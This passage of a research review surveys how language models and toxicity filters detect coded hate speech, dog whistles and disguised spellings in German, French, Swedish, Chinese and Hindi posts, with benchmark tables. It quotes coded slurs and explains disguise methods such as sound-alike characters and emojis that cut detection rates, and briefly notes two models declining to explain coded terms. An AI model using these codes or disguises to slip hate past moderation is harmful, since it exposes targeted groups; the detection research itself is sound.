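She then collects 100 posts containing the word, some from these channels and others from local newspapers and birdwatching groups. Two annotators see each post with its date and the post it replies to, but not the channel's name. They agree that 30 posts are coded and 50 are ordinary. Of the other 20, only the first annotator labels 12 as coded, and only the second labels the remaining eight as coded.

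The annotators agree on 80% of the posts. The first labels 42% as coded and the second 38%, so by chance alone they would agree on 0.42 × 0.38 + 0.58 × 0.62, or 51.9%. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the most that was possible:

κ = (0.80 − 0.519) / (1 − 0.519) = 0.58

Agreement between the annotators is too low for the researcher to proceed without looking at the disagreements. They differed over jokes about birds in posts on immigration, so she adds a rule and examples to her guide. The annotators settle 14 of the 20 disputed posts, and she puts the other six in a separate group.

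A finished pair of test items might look like this. Real posts rarely match so neatly, but the closer they are in wording and tone, the better.

| | Coded item | Innocent counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Text | "Die Zugvögel sind wieder da. Wann fliegen sie endlich heim?" ("The migratory birds are back. When will they finally fly home?") | The same |
| Replies to | A report on a new hostel for asylum seekers | A photograph of starlings on the town hall roof |
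| Label | Coded | Ordinary |
| Correct decoding | Refugees should leave | None |

A model that relies only on the word, or only on the impatient tone, will get one of the two items wrong. The researcher should also include posts such as "People are not *Zugvögel*", which refer to the coded meaning in order to reject it. She has to label the poster's stance in these, as in the German guide, and decide in advance whether a model should flag them.

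She also has to decide which items to publish. If posts with *Zugvögel* appear in both the public and the hidden part, a developer can train a model on the public ones, and the hidden ones will only test whether it learned that word. It is safer to assign each term to only one part, as Sasse and colleagues did with their seed terms. To prevent abuse, Steffen and colleagues share their messages only on request, for approved research. This also makes the messages less likely to end up in a model's training data.

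The entry will need updating too. The American Jewish Committee's glossary, one of those Kikkisetti and colleagues used, grew from 46 to 70 terms around the time of their study. For *Zugvögel*, the researcher would repeat the search every few months and add new forms and dates, keeping the old version so that earlier scores remain comparable. She would also note when newspapers first explained the code, because models trained after that date may recognise it from the articles.

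## How well do models recognise coded hate in German, French and Swedish?

Researchers have tested models on thousands of hateful posts in German and French, but mostly without recording which posts used coded language. A group at the University of Gothenburg has studied Swedish dog whistles specifically, but it hasn't measured how well a model identifies coded uses in real posts. The scores in all three languages are therefore indirect evidence, and their value depends on how each team chose and labelled its material.

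### Coded antisemitism and a German toxicity filter

Mihaljević and Steffen made the most direct German comparison of coded and open hate in 2023, but they tested a toxicity filter, not a modern language model. They ran German Telegram messages and tweets from the pandemic through Perspective API, the Google filter that Mendelsohn and colleagues had tested on English dog whistles. Encoded antisemitism, which need not mention Jews or Israel, made up about 49% of the antisemitic content on Telegram and explicit antisemitism 37%, so a filter that flagged only open hostility would have missed much of the antisemitic content.

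The filter Perspective scores a text from 0 to 1 on how likely readers are to see it as, for example, an "identity attack" (a hateful comment about who someone is). The median identity attack score was 0.83 for explicit antisemitism and 0.53 for encoded antisemitism. Perspective also scores toxicity, and Mihaljević and Steffen found that a threshold of 0.5 on that score would miss about a third of the explicit texts and more than half of those with encoded or Holocaust-related antisemitism.

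Explicit texts may be ruder in other ways, so this comparison doesn't prove that the codes lowered the scores. Mihaljević and Steffen tested this more directly. They took 89 openly antisemitic texts and replaced the words for Jews with common antisemitic codes, leaving everything else unchanged. Of the original texts, 69 had a toxicity score above 0.5. The code that lowered the scores most reduced that number to 49, but "satanic Freemason", another code for Jews, raised it to 76, probably because "satanic" sounds negative by itself. The filter's scores seem to have depended more on the tone of individual words than on the accusation.

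It also gave texts that criticised antisemitism the highest median scores in the dataset on every attribute except threat. For example, "The Holocaust did not happen" received a toxicity score of 0.13, while a sentence that called the Holocaust unique in its contempt for humanity received 0.79. Lowering the threshold to catch more codes would therefore have flagged many of these critical texts too.

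### Language models on posts about Jews and Israel

Wiedemann and Wehrend tested much newer models on German Facebook and Telegram posts from the three months before and after the Hamas attack on Israel of 7 October 2023. They wrote a codebook with 26 categories of antisemitism, including Holocaust denial, claims of a secret Jewish conspiracy and comparisons of Israel with Nazi Germany. They gave each model the codebook, with examples for every category, and asked it to label posts in batches of ten and explain its decisions.

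The codebook builds on the International Holocaust Remembrance Alliance's working definition of antisemitism. Critics say some of the definition's examples blur the line between hostility to Jews and legitimate criticism of Israel. A model's score therefore partly reflects how well it applies a disputed definition.

Wiedemann and Wehrend compared 15 open-weight models, which anyone can download, on 803 hand-labelled posts. The table gives six of the models' scores, in per cent, for deciding whether a post was antisemitic. The models were also given the name of each post's author.

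| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31b | 86 | 80 | 83 |
| Qwen 3 32b | 76 | 86 | 81 |
| gpt-oss 120b | 74 | 86 | 79 |
| Gemma 3 27b | 62 | 94 | 75 |
| Gemma 4 26b | 90 | 44 | 59 |
| Llama 3.1 8b | 50 | 52 | 51 |

Gemma 4 31b had the best balance of precision and recall. Gemma 4 26b was more precise but missed more than half of the antisemitic posts, so developers can't assume that models from the same family behave alike. Wiedemann and Wehrend didn't test closed commercial models, some of which may do better. They also improved their instructions to the models after seeing errors on posts from the same sample, which probably makes the scores slightly too high.

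The precision figures are also hard to apply to ordinary posts. gpt-oss 120b wrongly flagged about one in six harmless posts in the test, as calculated from its published scores. But when Wiedemann and Wehrend ran it on their full collection, it flagged only 1.7% of all Facebook posts, counting both correct and mistaken flags. The harmless posts in the test must have been unusually difficult, probably because the researchers chose about half the sample from posts that other models had suggested as examples of antisemitism.

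None of these figures is specific to coded posts, and Wiedemann and Wehrend's keyword search left out any post that didn't mention Jews, Israel or Zionism by name. gpt-oss 120b flagged 15.9% of the Telegram posts in the full collection, but that figure excludes posts that avoided the keywords. If encoded antisemitism was as common as in the pandemic channels Mihaljević and Steffen studied, the search missed a lot of it.

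gpt-oss 120b had an F1 of 74% on claims of secret Jewish, Israeli or "Zionist" power, the category closest to coded language. This was one of its better results. For posts that portray Jews or Israel as inherently evil, its F1 was only 37%. The models often confused this category with conspiracy claims or with accusations of genocide in Gaza. A model can mistake one accusation for another even when the post names its target openly.

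Wiedemann and Wehrend also tested the models without the authors' names. They expected the names to help because the newspaper *Jüdische Allgemeine*, for instance, often reports on antisemitic incidents but is very unlikely to endorse them. The names helped most of the older models. Wiedemann and Wehrend call the reduction in false positives drastic, although precision rose by a few points at most. The newest models gained little or nothing. If Henderson and McCready are right that insiders use what they know about a speaker to infer a hidden meaning, names should matter more for dog whistles than for open hate. This sample can't be used to test that, because most of its posts name Jews or Israel.

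### Posts from the German far right

Material from extremist circles should contain more codes, but a model's score on it is weak evidence of how well the model decodes them unless someone has labelled the codes. *Overview of the GermEval 2025 Shared Task on Harmful Content Detection* (Felser, Spranger and Siegel) describes a competition based mainly on tweets from the network of a right-wing extremist group. Eleven teams entered at least one of the three tasks.

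| Task | What a model had to decide | Best macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Calls to action | Does the tweet urge people to do something, legal or not? | 87.0% |
| Attacks on the democratic order | Is the tweet subversive, inflammatory, merely critical or none of these? | 71.2% |
| Violence | Does the tweet support, glorify, play down or announce violence? | 86.8% |

None of the tasks has a label for coded terms. Most annotators had little labelling experience, and one who didn't know a code would probably have labelled a coded threat as harmless. Four people labelled each tweet, and they agreed only modestly even on these broader questions, with a Fleiss' kappa of about 0.4 for each task. The main collection dates from December 2014 to July 2016, long before the term *Remigration* became notorious in Germany.

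The best systems still had trouble with hints. Annotators labelled the tweet "Donate a steak knife set" as supporting violence, and "Greetings from DDR 2.0", which compares today's Germany with the East German dictatorship, as criticism of the government. Readers need context or general knowledge to understand these tweets, but no insider vocabulary. A model that misses them may well miss dog whistles too, but the competition didn't measure that.

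Its results suggest that German training data helps. LLäMmlein 7B, a language model trained only on German text, won the violence task, and the German model ModernGBERT 1B won the task on calls to action. Multilingual models that teams prompted but did not train mostly did worse. That difference could be due to the method rather than the language, but the team behind both winning models also compared more than 30 models and found that those optimised for German did better than multilingual ones. The advantage could be larger for a code such as 444, which abbreviates a German slogan and probably appears mostly in German text.

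*A novel German TikTok hate speech dataset*, by Fillies, Theisen and colleagues, is a more recent source of far-right language. They collected 10,586 comments and developed 32 labels with experts on online extremism. Three trained annotators judged 13.76% of the comments hateful. Much of the hate targeted politicians, especially Greens, as well as women and immigrants. The juice box and other emoji codes circulate on TikTok, so comments from the platform would be useful for testing models on coded hate. But Fillies and colleagues analysed the comments' keywords, labels and sentiment, which doesn't show how well a model would decode them.

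### "Swedes" in French

In *TOXIFRENCH*, Delaval, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 53,622 comments posted between 2011 and 2025 on the forums of a French video-game site. They studied toxicity in general, including insults, threats and sexual content. They used OpenAI's small model GPT-4o-mini to explain what the comments meant, and three of its explanations show how differently it handled three kinds of indirect language.

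| Comment, in English | Kind of language | GPT-4o-mini's interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| An African version of "Aldophite Laire" will open extermination camps for whites | Disguised spelling | Recognised Adolf Hitler |
| "You mutilate your child at birth and feel like a father" | Implicit criticism | Recognised circumcision |
| "No more expensive than teachers and Swedes" | Dog whistle | Took it as a comparison of prices |

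In some French online communities, *Suédois* ("Swedes") is a sarcastic name for people of North African or Middle Eastern descent. GPT-4o-mini missed this meaning in a comment about prices and suggested that the comment might refer to the cost of living or a service in Sweden. In another example, the sound of an altered name and a mention of camps both point to Hitler, but the comment about prices contains no clue that it refers to immigrants. Three selected examples aren't enough to establish an error rate.

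Delaval and colleagues note that a human annotator who didn't know the code would probably make the same mistake. They see some advantage in a model that doesn't know every name and acronym, because memorised facts go out of date while the ability to reason from context remains useful. That argument is reasonable for comments that provide context, but the dataset consists of isolated comments of 5 to 25 words. A model can't work out who the "Swedes" are from a short comment about the price of teachers. It needs to have seen the code before or to see more of the conversation. To reduce such errors, Delaval and colleagues required GPT-4o-mini to name the type of implicit toxicity, such as a dog whistle or a personal attack, which may encourage a model to look for a hidden meaning but doesn't tell it what that meaning is.

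The benchmark has 1,388 comments, half of them toxic. GPT-4o-mini had the highest accuracy of the existing models, at 87%, followed by Mistral Large at 85.7% and GPT-4o at 84.4%. GPT-4o caught 99.3% of the toxic comments but also flagged 30% of the harmless ones. Llama Guard, a content moderation model, caught only 38% of the toxic comments. Delaval and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model, on their data and raised its accuracy from 77.2% to 86.5%. There isn't much room for higher scores, because two human annotators agreed on only about 90% of a sample.

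These scores are weak evidence of how well models recognise dog whistles, partly because of how the comments were labelled. A comment was automatically labelled non-toxic if GPT-4o-mini judged it non-toxic or rated its toxicity at 3 or less out of 10. This rule labelled about 90% of the full collection, and a native speaker labelled the rest. Delaval and colleagues checked the rule on a sample of 500 and found complete agreement with human annotators. But annotators who don't know a code will miss it if the model does, so their agreement doesn't show that the rule labelled coded hate correctly.

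A hostile remark about "Swedes" would therefore count as non-toxic if both read it literally. Delaval and colleagues argue that their method didn't favour GPT-4o-mini, since all the models agreed almost perfectly with humans on the automatically labelled comments. That agreement doesn't rule out errors on codes that neither the models nor the annotators recognised.

### What Swedish respondents hear

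Swedish has received unusual attention for a language of its size. Sasse and colleagues list three notable studies on detecting dog whistles in Swedish and only two in English. Unlike the English studies, the Swedish ones begin by asking members of the public what a term means to them.

Hertzberg, Sayeed and colleagues (2022), in *Distributional properties of political dogwhistle representations in Swedish BERT*, had a polling firm survey 1,000 people. Respondents read five sentences, each containing a suspected dog whistle, and replaced that word or phrase with what they thought it "really" meant. In the paper's example, "The Swedish unions are controlled by globalists", someone who replaces "globalists" with an antisemitic slur has picked up a hidden meaning, while someone who writes "people concerned with international affairs" has not. Annotators then sorted the answers into in-group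 and other readings.

The table covers three of the five expressions. The in-group meanings come from Boholm, Rönnerstrand and colleagues (2024), *Can political dogwhistles be predicted by distributional methods*.

| Expression | Ordinary meaning | In-group meaning | Unique answers | In-group answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *berika* | To enrich | Immigrants bring crime and destruction | 813 | 102 (13%) |
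| *förortsgäng* | Suburban gang | Immigrant gang | 816 | 172 (21%) |
| *återvandring* | Voluntary return migration | Deportation | 776 | 268 (35%) |

The percentages refer to unique answers, so they aren't exactly the shares of people who understood each code. They may also be higher than they would be in everyday reading, since asking what a word "really" means hints at a hidden meaning.

The annotators agreed perfectly on *förortsgäng* but less on *återvandring*, the Swedish counterpart of *Remigration*. Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.74 for *återvandring* in one round and 0.55 in the next. One likely reason is that the word's two meanings are similar. An answer such as "going back home" could describe either a free choice or a deportation.

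Hertzberg and colleagues then examined whether a language model represents the two readings differently. They put each answer back into its sentence and used Swedish Sentence-BERT to convert the sentence into a vector of 768 numbers. They trained a simple classifier on 70% of the vectors to separate in-group readings from others, and tested it on the rest. Its F1 was 98% for *berika*, 97% for *förortsgäng* and 85% for *återvandring*. K-means, which groups vectors without using labels, didn't reliably find the same division.

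The classifier's scores are high, but its task was much easier than disambiguation. Its input contained the words that respondents had written in place of the dog whistle, so it only had to separate sentences about "deportation" from sentences about "returning". In a real post, the same word, *återvandring*, can have either meaning. The experiment shows that the model represents the two meanings differently, which a detector would need, but not that the model can identify which one a writer intended.

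### Following a code through a Swedish forum

If a term acquires a hidden meaning in one community, its use there should change differently than it does elsewhere. Boholm and Sayeed (2023), in *Political dogwhistles and community divergence in semantic change*, compared Swedish dog whistles about immigration on two forums. Flashback, known for controversial and sometimes racist opinions, represented the in-group, and the less polarised Familjeliv ("Family Life") was the comparison. The terms changed meaning at different rates on the two forums, but words change for many reasons, and Boholm and Sayeed didn't systematically test whether the hidden meanings were responsible.

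Boholm and colleagues (2024) addressed this by using survey answers as reference points. The answers came from 1,045 people who completed a replacement test with twelve suspected dog whistles in early 2021. The researchers kept four that annotators could code reliably and that were common enough to trace: the three in the table above and *globalist*, which can refer to Jews, to opponents of nationalism or to an elite. They traced these terms through 785 million words from Flashback's politics section, from 2000 to 2022.

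In most versions of the method, they averaged the vectors of a term's uses in each year. They then measured how similar this average was to the survey's in-group answers (I) and to its ordinary answers (O), and calculated a ratio:

In-group/out-group ratio = I / (I + O)

In an invented example, suppose that in one year *återvandring* has a similarity of 0.4 to answers such as "deportation" and 0.6 to answers about voluntary return. The ratio is 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6), or 0.4. If both similarities are 0.6 the next year, the ratio rises to 0.5, so the term has moved towards its in-group meaning.

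Boholm and colleagues found that a term's overall vector moved further between two years when the ratio between its hidden and public meanings also changed more. This suggests that the balance between these meanings accounts for some of the change in how Flashback users use the terms. Newer models such as BERT captured the relationship better than an older method that gives each word a single vector per year.

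The method has limits as a detector. The statistical test used the size of each change in the ratio, not its direction, so a term losing its hidden meaning would count the same as one gaining it. A rising ratio might also come from users explaining or criticising the code. *Förortsgäng* occurred only 227 times in 23 years, so there is little data for most years.

A yearly average also can't show which of that year's posts are coded. It could alert moderators to a word whose meaning is shifting, but someone would still have to read the posts to decide whether each writer meant deportation or a voluntary move.

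## How well do models recognise coded hate in Chinese?

Coded language has probably been tested more in Chinese than in any other language except English, partly because of censorship and partly because Chinese writing gives users many ways to disguise a word. Xiao, Hu and colleagues (2024) report in *ToxiCloakCN* that heavy censorship based on word lists has led Chinese internet users to replace large parts of their sentences with sound-alike characters or emojis. Word-list filters also miss offensive phrases made up of individually harmless words, according to *NLP-Based Review for Toxic Comment Detection Tailored to the Chinese Cyberspace* (2026).

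Most of these tests cover ordinary abuse about gender, race, region or sexuality, and some cover jokes or restaurant reviews. None measures how well models recognise the codes of organised extremists. Several reuse posts from ToxiCN, the collection used in Wei and colleagues' study of coding methods, so they aren't fully independent of one another.

### Sound-alikes and altered characters

Besides using sound-alike characters, a writer can disguise a word such as 好吃 (*hǎo chī*, "tasty") by replacing the second character, 吃 ("eat"), with a phonetic symbol for its sound, or by splitting it into its two halves, 口乞 ("mouth" and "beg"). A Chinese reader can recognise the word from the sound of the symbol or the shape of the two halves together. A language model receives text as a series of numbered units, and these changes produce different units.

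Xiao and colleagues took 4,582 posts from ToxiCN, half of them offensive, and used a program to replace about 30% of the characters in each post with sound-alikes. A second version used emojis instead. GPT-4o, the best model in this 2024 test, had a macro-F1 of 79.6% on the original posts, 72.7% on those with sound-alikes and 75.4% on those with emojis.

A seemingly modest drop in macro-F1 like that one can hide a larger loss of recall. Yang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Multimodal Challenges in Toxic Chinese Detection*, applied eight kinds of disguise to about 2,500 toxic posts from the same collection and reported recall separately. GPT-4o flagged 81.3% of the original posts but only 49.0% of the versions with sound-alikes. Recall for o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, fell from 91.8% to 48.6%.

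Models from Chinese developers had no clear advantage. Qwen-turbo caught 68.1% of the posts disguised with sound-alikes, but DeepSeek-V3 caught only 39.0%. The language of the instructions made a large difference. Across all eight disguises, GPT-4o caught an average of 72.6% of toxic posts when instructed in Chinese and 44.3% when instructed in English.

One disguise raised GPT-4o's detection rate instead of lowering it. When Yang and colleagues wrote the toxic words in the traditional characters used in Taiwan and Hong Kong, the model flagged 93.7% of the posts, more than in their original form. The meaning hadn't changed, so the unusual characters themselves may have made the model more likely to flag a post.

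### Disguises that real users chose

Guo, He and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Pronunciation*, collected 500 real comments from the Chinese social network RedNote, all of which replace words with similar-sounding characters, letters or digits. They used real comments because people often choose characters that only roughly match the original sound, while a program that swaps characters using a dictionary produces fairly regular substitutions. Half of the comments are offensive, and the other half are mostly wordplay or typing errors, so a model can't succeed by treating every substitution as abuse.

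The best model, o3-mini, had an F1 of 67.2%. On a balanced set like this, a program that flagged every comment would get 66.7%, but all its errors would be false positives. o3-mini's errors were mostly missed hateful comments, with a precision of 87.7% and a recall of only 54.4%. GPT-4o had a higher precision of 94.8% and a lower recall of 43.6%.

Guo and colleagues also asked five models to reason step by step before answering, which lowered the F1 of all five. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, missed 132 of the 250 offensive comments, up from 104, although its false alarms fell from 38 to 15. One comment literally means that a building is sheltered from the wind, but read aloud it sounds like a crude way of saying that an idiot has gone mad. GPT-4o's written reasoning described it as an ordinary statement with no sound-alikes.

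Adding the pronunciation worked better. GPT-4o's F1 rose from 59.7% to 65.1% when Guo and colleagues supplied each comment in pinyin as well as in characters. Xiao and colleagues had concluded that pinyin doesn't help, and the three smaller models in their study scored lower with it. But in the same study GPT-4o improved slightly on posts with sound-alikes, from 72.7% to 74.1%, so the benefit may depend on how well a model can already read pinyin.

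The type of substitution also mattered. Qwen2.5-72B had an F1 of 89.1% on comments that substituted Latin letters and 57.4% on those that substituted other Chinese characters, but abbreviations in Latin letters were among the hardest disguises in Yang and colleagues' test. A likely explanation is that RedNote users often choose established abbreviations, which a model may have memorised, while Yang and colleagues abbreviated whatever toxic word a post contained.

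### Understanding or suspicion?

Yang and colleagues then tried to improve GPT-4o-mini with very few examples, either by putting solved examples into the prompt or, in a separate experiment, by fine-tuning the model (training it further) on as few as ten samples. They also had native speakers check whether the model interpreted the disguised words correctly. The table gives the results for split characters, in per cent. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless posts that the model flagged.

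| Method | Toxic posts detected | False alarms | Disguises misread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 59.0 | 2.7 | Not reported |
| Solved examples in the prompt | 87.1 | 4.0 | 73.3 |
| Fine-tuning on ten samples | 98.1 | 30.6 | 74.1 |
| Three-step instructions | 97.3 | 3.2 | 47.8 |

Fine-tuning on ten samples raised recall from 59.0% to 98.1%, and from 50.5% to 98.6% for abbreviations in Latin letters. But recall doesn't count false positives, and the model now flagged nearly a third of harmless posts, including one that admired a man for running five kilometres a day and joked that the writer's own legs would break. Training on 20 or 40 samples gave similar results.

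Suppose that 100 of 10,000 posts are toxic and use split characters. At the rates in the table, the original model would catch 59 of them and wrongly flag about 270 harmless posts. The fine-tuned model would catch 98 and wrongly flag about 3,030. Moderators using the fine-tuned model would have to read about 2,760 more harmless posts to find 39 more toxic ones.

Ten samples are far too few to teach a model the thousands of ways to split Chinese characters, but they can teach it to answer "toxic" more readily. The native speakers' checks support this explanation, showing that the fine-tuned model often flagged a post correctly but misunderstood what it said. It misread the disguise in 74.1% of cases with split characters and 63.0% of those with abbreviations.

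Including solved examples in the prompt seems much safer, since false alarms rose only to 4.0%. However, the model still misread 73.3% of the split characters. In one comment, it mistook the two halves of "monkey" for "dog" and part of "discriminate" for "whore". The flag still counted as correct because the comment insulted someone.

The low false-alarm rate may also understate how often models would flag harmless posts that contain disguised words. Yang and colleagues disguised only the toxic words, so a model could improve its score by treating any disguise as a sign of abuse, without raising its false-alarm rate. A fairer test would include harmless posts with the same disguises, as the RedNote collection does.

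The three-step instructions told the model to look for signs of abuse, restore any altered words, and only then judge the post. The prompt also contained solved examples. Misreadings fell to 47.8%, which is still high, and false alarms barely changed. Reasoning probably helps only if it includes decoding. Guo and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning lowers scores, but their models could reason about the literal sentence without restoring the original wording.

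Larger training sets may also avoid some of the damage. In *Enhancing Chinese Offensive Language Detection with Homophonic Perturbation*, Wu, Ji and colleagues (2025) trained models to connect the spelling, sound and meaning of original and altered text. They report better results on ToxiCloakCN and on COLD, a widely used collection of offensive Chinese posts, with larger gains on posts about gender and region.

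### Ordinary words with a hidden meaning

One post in ToxiCloakCN says that "surprise eggs" had better roll around. GPT-4o read this as a joke about chocolate eggs with toys inside, but the term is an insult for overweight women. Restoring the spelling wouldn't have helped, because the writer had spelled the term correctly. Dog whistles also hide their meaning in everyday words, although this post is ordinary misogyny with no particular link to extremists.

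In *Fine-Grained Chinese Hate Speech Understanding*, Bai, Yang and colleagues (2025) compiled a lexicon of 830 coded terms from Chinese forums. Each entry lists the groups the term usually targets and explains its literal and hateful meanings. The team divided the terms into those with altered sounds or characters and those with a hidden meaning, such as "tank", an insult for larger women.

The division isn't exact. The character 默 (*mò*, "silence") combines the characters for "black" and "dog", and racists use it as a slur for Black people. By Bai and colleagues' definitions it belongs with the altered characters, but it is also an ordinary word, so outsiders could easily overlook the slur.

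Bai and colleagues asked six models to extract the hateful terms from posts. The table gives each model's recall in per cent. A term counts as found if the model marked roughly the right words.

| Model | Altered sounds or characters | Hidden meaning |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 81.0 | 78.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9 | 64.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.2 | 55.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 54.3 | 60.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 51.9 | 63.5 |
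| GPT-4o | 38.3 | 44.6 |

Four of the six models were better at finding hidden meanings than disguised spellings, though Claude was only very slightly better. The choice of model mattered much more than the type of term, with DeepSeek-V3 finding almost twice as many terms as GPT-4o. The figures don't include precision, so they don't penalise a model for marking many harmless words.

The rest of the post may also have revealed the coded term's meaning. Bai and colleagues note that posts with coded terms often express hatred more openly than other posts. If "tank" appears next to an insult about a woman's body, a model doesn't need to have learned the code. Writers of deniable dog whistles will usually avoid such clues.

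Bai and colleagues also asked models to explain coded terms and compared their explanations with human ones. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet declined to answer because of their safety restrictions. GPT-4o still served as the judge, and it preferred DeepSeek-V3's explanation to the human one in 76.9% of cases for hidden meanings and 63.8% for altered terms. Bai and colleagues suggest that altered terms are harder to explain because the model must restore the original word before interpreting it. These figures measure GPT-4o's preferences and don't show how often DeepSeek-V3 was right.

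Training on the lexicon alone also made the small model Qwen2.5-7B wrongly flag more harmless posts. Its recall on COLD rose from 50.9% to 87.8%, but precision fell from 79.8% to 59.9%. F1 rose by nine points to 71.2%, while accuracy fell from 70.3% to 66.0%. When Bai and colleagues trained the model on the lexicon and then on COLD's own posts, precision rose to 86.3%, but recall fell to 59.7%. The resulting F1 of 70.6% was only about two points higher than after training on COLD's posts alone. *New Terms, New Toxicity* (2026) presents a newer lexicon of 974 terms and a method that lets models search for unfamiliar ones.

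### Coded language that is mostly harmless

Chinese speakers also use codes to joke or to warn one another about bad restaurants. *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* collected 7,744 Chinese reviews of American businesses on Google Maps, 900 of them coded. A review counted as coded only if the writer had altered a word's sound, form or symbols, so a term like "tank", which is obscure only to people without the background, wouldn't count. The results are therefore more relevant to disguised spelling than to dog whistles.

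DeepSeek-V3.2 had the best F1 for detecting coded reviews, at 78%, with 77% precision and 79% recall. Coded reviews made up about 12% of the collection but only 0.35% of an initial sample of 5,391 restaurant reviews, so precision would be much lower in everyday use. A list of known codes would miss many new ones, because 111 of the 184 coded expressions occurred only once.

The researchers also asked models to predict each review's star rating and measured the mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between predicted and actual stars. GPT-5-mini's error was 0.68 on coded reviews and 0.55 after the researchers replaced the codes with plain wording, close to its 0.52 on ordinary reviews. DeepSeek-V3.2's error was about 0.8 with or without the codes, compared with 0.47 on ordinary reviews. Failure to decode the reviews therefore doesn't explain every error, and coded reviews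 may be harder to rate for other reasons, such as mixed opinions.

A more demanding test uses *Chouxiang* ("abstract") language, a mixture of sound-alikes, emojis and in-jokes. It developed around 2015 among viewers of a Chinese live-streaming site, who used it to insult streamers and later to avoid censorship. Young people now use it widely for harmless humour. *Exploring the Capability Boundaries of LLMs in Mastering of Chinese Chouxiang Language* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) compiles 1,099 examples and tests 14 models on six tasks. The table shows the results for three of the tasks, in per cent.

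| Model | Is the text toxic? (accuracy) | Full translation into standard Chinese | Choosing the fitting phrase in a dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 75.1 | 40.8 | 78 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 73.1 | 44.9 | 53 |
| GPT-5.2 | 69.4 | 39.7 | 56 |

The models judged toxicity correctly about 70% of the time but fully translated fewer than half of the texts. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since guessing would score about 50% on the first task and almost zero on the second. Still, the models must have judged many texts that they couldn't fully decode. They also translated toxic texts less accurately than harmless ones.

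DeepSeek-V3.2 came first, but it also scored the translations, including its own, which may have helped it. Its scores did agree closely with human scores on a sample of 150. The instructions required an answer with no explanation, so the models might do better if they could restore the text step by step.

Lin and colleagues also gave the dialogue task to five people. The three who knew the subculture got 95% right, and the two who didn't got 64%, which is better than GPT-5.2 but worse than Doubao. Five people are too few for a precise comparison, but the gap suggests that the task requires knowledge of the community and not just fluent Chinese.

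### What should carry over to other languages

Fine-tuning on a few samples probably has the same effect in any script. A model fine-tuned on ten neo-Nazi posts about egg dumplings could easily start flagging harmless recipes as hateful. The developer would notice this only if the test set included harmless posts about the dish, just as Chinese tests need harmless sound-alikes.

The gap between flagging and decoding should also appear in other languages. De Kock and colleagues found it in English when they tested Llama 3.3 on the Incels' vocabulary. Writing the instructions in the language of the posts may also help in other languages, but Yang and colleagues tested this only for Chinese.

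Terms like "tank" don't depend on a particular writing system, since they work in the same way as the Swedish "culture enricher". They should therefore be about as hard for models to recognise, but the scores won't transfer between languages. DeepSeek-V3's 78.2% may depend heavily on the amount of Chinese text in its training data, and it would poorly predict how well the model finds hidden meanings in Swedish.

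The results on sound-alikes and split characters depend most on the script. A Chinese writer can replace every character in a word and keep its sound, but a disguised word in an alphabet usually keeps some of its letters, as HKNKRZ keeps all the consonants of *Hakenkreuz*. A 40-point drop on Chinese sound-alikes is therefore not evidence that German would show a similar drop. Adding pinyin has no close equivalent in German either, because German spelling already shows roughly how a word sounds. The emoji results may carry over somewhat better, since the juice box, like many Chinese emoji codes, depends on the sound of a word.

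## How well do models recognise coded hate in Russian, Hindi, Arabic and African languages?

The tests discussed here for Russian, Hindi, Arabic and African languages measure how well models detect hate speech or radical content as a whole. They do not label coded terms separately, so they give no precision or recall for dog whistles. Some of the Chinese tests at least distinguish hidden meanings from altered spellings.

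A model's overall score sets only loose limits on how well it recognises coded hate. Suppose a model catches 800 of the 1,000 hateful posts in a test set. If 50 of those 1,000 posts are coded, it may have caught all of the coded ones or none. If 500 are coded, it must have caught at least 300 of them, or 60%, because it missed only 200 posts in total. But the studies don't report how many of their hateful posts are coded.

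Low scores on explicit hate are more informative than high ones, because a model that often misses "I hate Muslims" in a language or script is unlikely to recognise a subtle hint in it.

### Hindi in two scripts

Many Indians type Hindi in Latin letters instead of the Devanagari script and mix it with English. Hindi has no standard spelling in Latin letters, so the same word can appear in different forms, an effect similar to disguised spelling even though the writers aren't trying to evade filters. *DweshVaani* (Srivastava, 2025) quotes YouTube comments that spell the word for "not" as both "nahi" and "nhi". Another comment begins "Bharat main pahle Hindu hi the", which roughly means "At first there were only Hindus in India". "Main" and "the" look like English words but here mean "in" and "were", so a model has to identify each word's language before it can interpret the sentence.

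Mistakes can happen even before a post reaches a hate speech classifier. Shahid, Elswah and Vashistha (2025), in *Think Outside the Data*, interviewed 22 specialists in harmful content and language technology, most of whom worked on Tamil, Swahili, Maghrebi Arabic or Quechua. Researchers reported that tools for collecting posts often mistook code-mixed or Latin-script text for English. If the same happens to Hindi, a moderation system may send the post to an English classifier that can't process the Hindi words.

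Srivastava tested models on 1,155 comments on videos about controversial religious topics. The models had to decide whether each comment attacked Christianity, Hinduism, Islam or no religion. The attacks range from open hostility to sarcasm such as "Yeh hain peace wala religion musalman", roughly "So this is the religion of peace, Muslims". Like the Swedish "culture enricher", the phrase turns a compliment into mockery, but this comment names its target. The labels don't separate sarcasm from open hostility.

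The table shows the percentage of comments that each of six models classified correctly. "Similar" examples are labelled comments that a program chose because they resemble the comment being classified.

| Model | Tuned for Indian languages? | No examples | Four random examples | Four similar examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | No | 50.0 | 54.9 | 63.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | No | 46.0 | 56.2 | 58.9 |
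| Llama 3.1 8B | No | 44.7 | 49.8 | 56.4 |
| Indic-Gemma | Yes | 45.6 | 54.0 | 54.0 |
| Nemotron-4-Hindi | Yes | 41.1 | 54.9 | 57.7 |
| Airavata | Yes | 34.0 | 43.5 | 60.4 |

Without examples, every model was less accurate than a program that always answers "no religion", which would be right 52.3% of the time. The program's macro-F1 would be only about 17%, though, compared with 44.2% for GPT-4o mini. A moderator still couldn't rely on any of these models without further training.

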